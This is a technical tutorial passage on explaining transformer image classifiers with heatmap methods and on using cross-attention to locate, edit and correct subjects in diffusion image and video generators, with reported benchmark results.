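### Are smaller models easier to explain?

The slides illustrate this question with a single comparison of CLIP models, which is far too little to answer it. A proper test would vary a model's size while keeping its design and training the same. Nishankar and colleagues tested networks with about 9 million to 88 million parameters, but they say they can't separate the effect of size from that of design, which also varied.

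The closest comparison is between two sizes of EfficientViT, with 9 and 24 million parameters. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box 70% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered images, scored 80% on the smaller and 90% on the larger. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank, scored 90% on both. So even within one family of models, which model scored higher depended on the explanation method.

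A heatmap that misses the object can still be a correct explanation, because the larger model may be using the background. Baxevanakis and colleagues found stray high-attention patches in small models too, so using a small model doesn't guarantee clean attention maps.

### Going beyond attention

TiBA and GAE use gradients to correct the attention maps, but their final heatmap is still a product of such maps. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, carries relevance back through the whole attention computation to the input. A head's output is its attention weights times the values, so AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It approximates the softmax as linear near the current input and passes the weights' half back through it to the queries and keys. A patch can therefore get credit for the content it supplied as well as for the attention it received. Some earlier LRP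 methods for transformers skipped the small network that follows attention in each layer, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

AttnLRP's rules assume ordinary softmax attention, so Nishankar and colleagues could run it on only one of their seven transformers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, a possible solution meant for any architecture. It works on the graph of basic operations that machine-learning software records when a network runs.

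Bakish and colleagues, who include Chefer and Wolf, found that earlier LRP methods for transformers gave no relevance to a patch's position. A patch's starting token is the sum of a vector for its content and a vector for its position. If content contributes 3 to some entry of the token and position contributes 1, these methods omit a quarter of that entry's relevance from the explanation. Their method keeps the two shares separate as it traces relevance back through the model, then adds up the positive parts at the end. It outperformed AttnLRP on images and text, and in some cases the relevance of position alone beat standard methods.

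*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with gradients. Each layer of a transformer in effect multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. For a single number, this is like computing x × x, where the first x is the weight. At x = 3 the gradient is 6, but the weight applied is only 3, and the other 3 comes from how the weight would change if x did. DAVE keeps the applied weight and drops the other part, which tends to be unstable. To remove the grid patterns that patches leave, it then makes maps for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each map back, and averages them.

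Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE's highest point fell on the object more often than any rival's on all four standard models they tested. On ViT-B, the rates were 60.2% for DAVE, 58.4% for AttnLRP and 55.0% for TiBA. But TiBA had the largest share of its map inside the object's box on ViT-B, at 80.8%, compared with 78.6% for DAVE and 60.8% for AttnLRP. TiBA also beat AttnLRP on this measure on all four models. The August 2026 benchmark showed that boxes are a lenient target, but TiBA is clearly still a competitive baseline, and it doesn't need 50 copies of every image.

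All these methods produce heatmaps, which show where the evidence is but not how the model processes it. To study that, researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features that people can often interpret, and circuit analysis, which traces how such features combine to produce an output.

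## How can attention maps guide image generation and editing?

A classifier's heatmap explains a prediction the model has already made. An image generator, however, builds its picture over many steps and has attention maps from the first step, so researchers can intervene while the picture is forming. The last part of the tutorial covered three methods for doing this through cross-attention.

### How words reach the picture

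Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, is a latent diffusion model, so it works on compressed images instead of pixels. An encoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into an image. During training, a denoising network learns to predict the random noise added to a latent, given the noisy latent, the prompt and the step number. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each of perhaps 50 steps, and decodes the result.

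The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which work on grids from 64 by 64 regions down to 8 by 8. In each region, the weights on the words add up to 1, so a larger weight on one word leaves less for the others. But as Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attend-and-Excite*, nothing ensures that every word gets a large weight in some region.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a word's maps show where its object is. Their method, DAAM, enlarges all of the word's maps to the size of the image and adds them up over heads, layers and steps. It avoids gradients, which would require a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step. They generated 200 images, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with randomly swapped nouns, and outlined by hand each named object that appeared. With a cut-off at 40% of the map's maximum,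 the overlap with these outlines (mIoU) was 60.7 for the ordinary captions and 58.3 for those with swapped nouns. Marking the whole image scored about 20, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline whatever a text describes, scored about 71.

This is good evidence that the maps locate objects, but only objects that are in the picture. Tang and colleagues found that the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" produced only one of the two animals. The word for a missing animal still has a map, and in an example from Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, where Stable Diffusion drew a cat but left out the frog, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions.

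DAAM also treats all heads equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) gets better maps by choosing the heads that respond most to the target concept.

### Prompt-to-Prompt

Changing one word of a prompt often changes the whole picture, even with the same starting noise. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) preserves the layout by reusing attention maps. The method runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the new prompt's cross-attention maps with the old prompt's, but keeps the new prompt's values. Hertz and colleagues worked with Imagen, a Google generator that first generates a 64-by-64-pixel image and then enlarges it.

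Suppose a region on top of the cake gives "lemon" a weight of 0.7, and the prompt then changes from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake". After the replacement, that region gives "pumpkin" the same weight, so it takes in pumpkin content instead of lemon. In the published example, even the lemons in the background turned into pumpkins.

Copying the maps at every step can restrict the edit too much, as when a bicycle that should have become a car stayed a bicycle. The composition settles early, so the method can copy the maps for only the first part of the process and then use the maps from the new prompt.

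If the user adds a phrase, as in "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the method copies the map columns for the old words and leaves the new words' columns unchanged. A third kind of edit, reweighting, multiplies one word's column by a number between −2 and 2, which can make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy. The other columns don't change, so a region's weights no longer add up to 1.

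Prompt-to-Prompt can't move an object to another part of the picture, and its maps are too coarse for very precise edits. It also needs the noise that the picture started from, which a real photograph doesn't have.

### Editing a real photograph

Inversion means finding noise from which the model would generate a given photograph. DDIM, which generates images without adding fresh randomness at each step, can run approximately in reverse, from the photograph's latent to noise. Each reverse step should use the network's prediction for the next, noisier latent. That latent isn't available yet, so the method uses the prediction for the current one, which introduces a small error.

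Guidance makes these errors much larger. To follow the prompt more closely, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = w · ε(prompt) + (1 − w) · ε(empty)

The guidance weight w is 7.5 by default. If one entry of the prediction is 1.0 with the prompt and 0.8 without it, the guided value is 7.5 × 1.0 − 6.5 × 0.8 = 2.3. An error of 0.02 in only the prediction with the prompt would become 0.15. Setting w to 1 turns guidance off and gives a rough copy of the photograph, but substantial edits need strong guidance.

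Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, first invert the photograph with w = 1 and record the latent at every step. They then generate from the resulting noise with w = 7.5, and adjust the empty prompt's vectors at each step so that the next latent lands close to the recorded one:

minimise over ∅ₜ: ‖z*ₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁(z̄ₜ, ∅ₜ, C)‖²

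Here z*ₜ₋₁ is the recorded latent, z̄ₜ is the latent reached so far, ∅ₜ holds the empty prompt's vectors for this step, and C holds the real prompt's vectors. The function zₜ₋₁ performs one guided step. The empty prompt's prediction has a weight of −6.5, so adjusting it can correct a large drift.

Null-text inversion leaves the network and the real prompt's vectors unchanged, so the user can then edit the words with Prompt-to-Prompt. Optimising the real prompt's vectors instead produced copies that were about as accurate, but it concentrated much of the picture's content in one or a few tokens, which made edits worse. Null-text inversion takes about a minute on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and one inversion is enough for many edits.

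In a study with 50 participants, people chose null-text inversion over three other text-only editing methods 65.1% of the time, while the runner-up got 16.6% of choices. The original caption has to mention whatever the user wants to edit. For example, if the user wants to change the print on a shirt, the caption should say that the shirt has a drawing on it, because otherwise no word has a useful attention map for the print.

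*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) removes the optimisation. It argues that the optimised vectors are approximately those of the real prompt, so it uses the real prompt for both predictions. They are then equal, and the guidance formula reduces to ε(prompt), the same as with w = 1. The published version, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (2025), reports visually equivalent copies at more than 30 times the speed.

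### Attend-and-Excite

Attend-and-Excite addresses missing subjects, a failure that Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues call "catastrophic neglect". At each step, it averages Stable Diffusion's 16-by-16 cross-attention maps over layers and heads. It discards the start-of-text token, which always gets a large weight, and applies a softmax to the remaining tokens. It then blurs the maps slightly so that each region's value depends on its neighbours. Without the blur, a tiny crown-like patch on a rabbit's head could satisfy the method even if the picture had no full crown.

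The loss is

L = max over subjects s of (1 − max over regions of Aₛ)

where Aₛ is the blurred map for subject s. The paper illustrates the method with "A lion with a crown". Suppose the highest value is 0.8 in the lion's map and 0.15 in the crown's (both numbers are invented). The lion's term is 0.2 and the crown's is 0.85, so the loss is 0.85, and only the crown affects the next update:

z′ = z − α∇L

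The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each number in the latent z, and α sets the size of the update and falls gradually from 20 towards 10. The method changes the latent, not the network's weights. If the crown's peak later rises to 0.9, the lion has the lower peak and determines the next update.

The updates stop after 25 of the 50 steps because later updates barely affect the layout and add visual flaws. The method also checks that every subject's peak has reached 0.05 at step 0, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. If a crown's peak were only 0.15 at step 10, the method would keep updating the latent until the peak reached 0.5, up to a maximum of 20 updates. The thresholds rise gradually because too many updates at once can produce a latent unlike those the network was trained on and make the picture incoherent.

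Reweighting in Prompt-to-Prompt doesn't solve the problem because it strengthens a word's influence only where the word already has some. If the crown is missing from the picture, there is nowhere to strengthen the influence of "crown".

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues tested 276 simple prompts, each naming two animals, two objects, or one of each, and generated 64 images per prompt with each method. For one measure, they used a captioning model to describe each image and compared the caption with the prompt. In a separate study, 65 people chose which method's images best matched the prompt, and their votes were split between the team's method and two others.

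| | Two animals | Animal and object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity, Stable Diffusion | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.765 |
| Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| Votes, Stable Diffusion | 2.3% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Votes, Attend-and-Excite | 90.7% | 77.6% | 77.2% |

The votes are stronger evidence than the similarity scores, which don't measure how often both subjects appeared. Another measure scored only the worse-depicted subject in each image, and Attend-and-Excite raised that score by at least 7%. The better-depicted subject scored slightly lower than before. Generating an image took 9.7 seconds instead of 5.6, or about 15 when the method had to repeat its updates.

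The method can't make Stable Diffusion draw what it never learned to draw, and unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, may look less realistic. It also doesn't solve relations such as "riding on" or "beneath", since the loss only requires each subject to have a strong attention peak somewhere.

### What a changed image proves

Prompt-to-Prompt is the clearest evidence that attention affects what a generator draws. With the same noise and the same new prompt, the new image keeps the original layout only when the original attention maps are copied in. DAAM's overlap scores can't show this effect because they compare maps with finished images.

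Attend-and-Excite is less direct evidence because it changes the latent, which affects every part of the network, not just the crown's attention. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues also say that the maps can count as a faithful explanation once both subjects appear. But covering the right objects makes the maps plausible, not necessarily faithful, and the method has already pushed each map towards a high peak.

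These generation and editing results don't prove that a heatmap explains a classifier, because adding a crown to a generated picture and running a perturbation test are different experiments on different networks.

### Do the methods work on newer generators?

The three methods were designed for U-Nets, which are mostly convolutional networks with some attention layers. Many newer generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, instead use multimodal diffusion transformers, which process text and image tokens in one joint attention calculation, as *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) describes. A region's attention weights on words and on other regions therefore sum to 1 together. Each layer also updates the words' vectors with information from the image.

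*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) locates objects in Flux better than the model's raw attention maps do. It adds tokens for concepts such as "dragon" or "sky", which attend to the image tokens and to each other. The image and prompt tokens can't attend to the concept tokens, so the picture doesn't change. To locate a concept, the method takes the dot product of the attention layer's output for that concept and its output for each image region. Unlike attention weights, these outputs include the value vectors.

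ConceptAttention scored an mIoU of 71.0 on the outlined photographs from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's segmentation test, against 59.9 for Flux's raw cross-attention. DAAM scored 64.6 with SDXL, a larger U-Net version of Stable Diffusion, a little more than TiBA scored on a classifier. ConceptAttention's score shows that Flux's attention outputs contain precise information about where things are. Helbling and colleagues didn't test whether changing those outputs changes the picture in the expected way.

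Other researchers have adapted attention-based editing to these models. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) presents a method that also works on real photographs and on models that need only a few steps to generate an image. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adjusts both the keys, which affect where attention goes, and the values, which determine what information it passes on.

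Null-text inversion is also still in use. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) builds on it. *DirectEdit* (2026), an inversion method for flow-based generators such as Flux, has an equivalent objective but corrects the latent instead of the empty prompt.

Missing subjects remain a problem too. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), FLUX.1-Dev scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects, 0.44 with four and 0.18 with six. The paper's correction adjusts 300 of the model's 1,368 attention heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. Like Attend-and-Excite, it intervenes early and does not require retraining the generator, but it has to select the relevant heads first.

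So the general approach also applies to these models, though the original procedures need changes. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that most studies of attention in these models cover particular tasks or layers, and that there is no unified account of how attention changes from step to step.

### From diagnosis to correction

Chefer has continued to use interpretation to find out why models fail and then correct them. According to the Technion's abstract for her April 2025 talk, *Toward Generative Models that Understand the Visual World*, she began by analysing why image and video generators struggle with space and motion, then presented methods based on the findings. Her biography describes her research as "understanding, interpreting, and correcting" models' predictions. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, included a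 talk with the same title and abstract in a lecture series on explainability.

In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to video generators, which produced errors such as a jogger stepping repeatedly on the same leg. They suspected the training loss, which compares videos pixel by pixel and so might reward correct colours and textures more than correct motion. They added noise to 35,000 training videos and compared the model's loss before and after shuffling the frames. Shuffling made almost no difference to the loss until about step 60 of 100, although a separate experiment showed that those early steps determine the coarse motion.

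VideoJAM corrects the problem by training the model to predict both appearance and motion, represented as optical flow, which records how far each pixel moves between frames. It adds two linear layers and then fine-tunes the whole network on 3 million videos. During generation, the model's own motion prediction helps guide the video. Unlike Attend-and-Excite, VideoJAM needs further training, and it doesn't use attention maps to diagnose or correct the problem.

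Raters preferred VideoJAM's motion to the original model's in 82.0% of comparisons at 4 billion parameters and 72.7% at 30 billion. The original models hadn't had the extra fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting motion. But the corrected model became much more sensitive to shuffled frames, which supports the diagnosis. VideoJAM still struggles with small moving objects and complicated physical contact. In one failed clip, a ball changes direction before the player's foot touches it.
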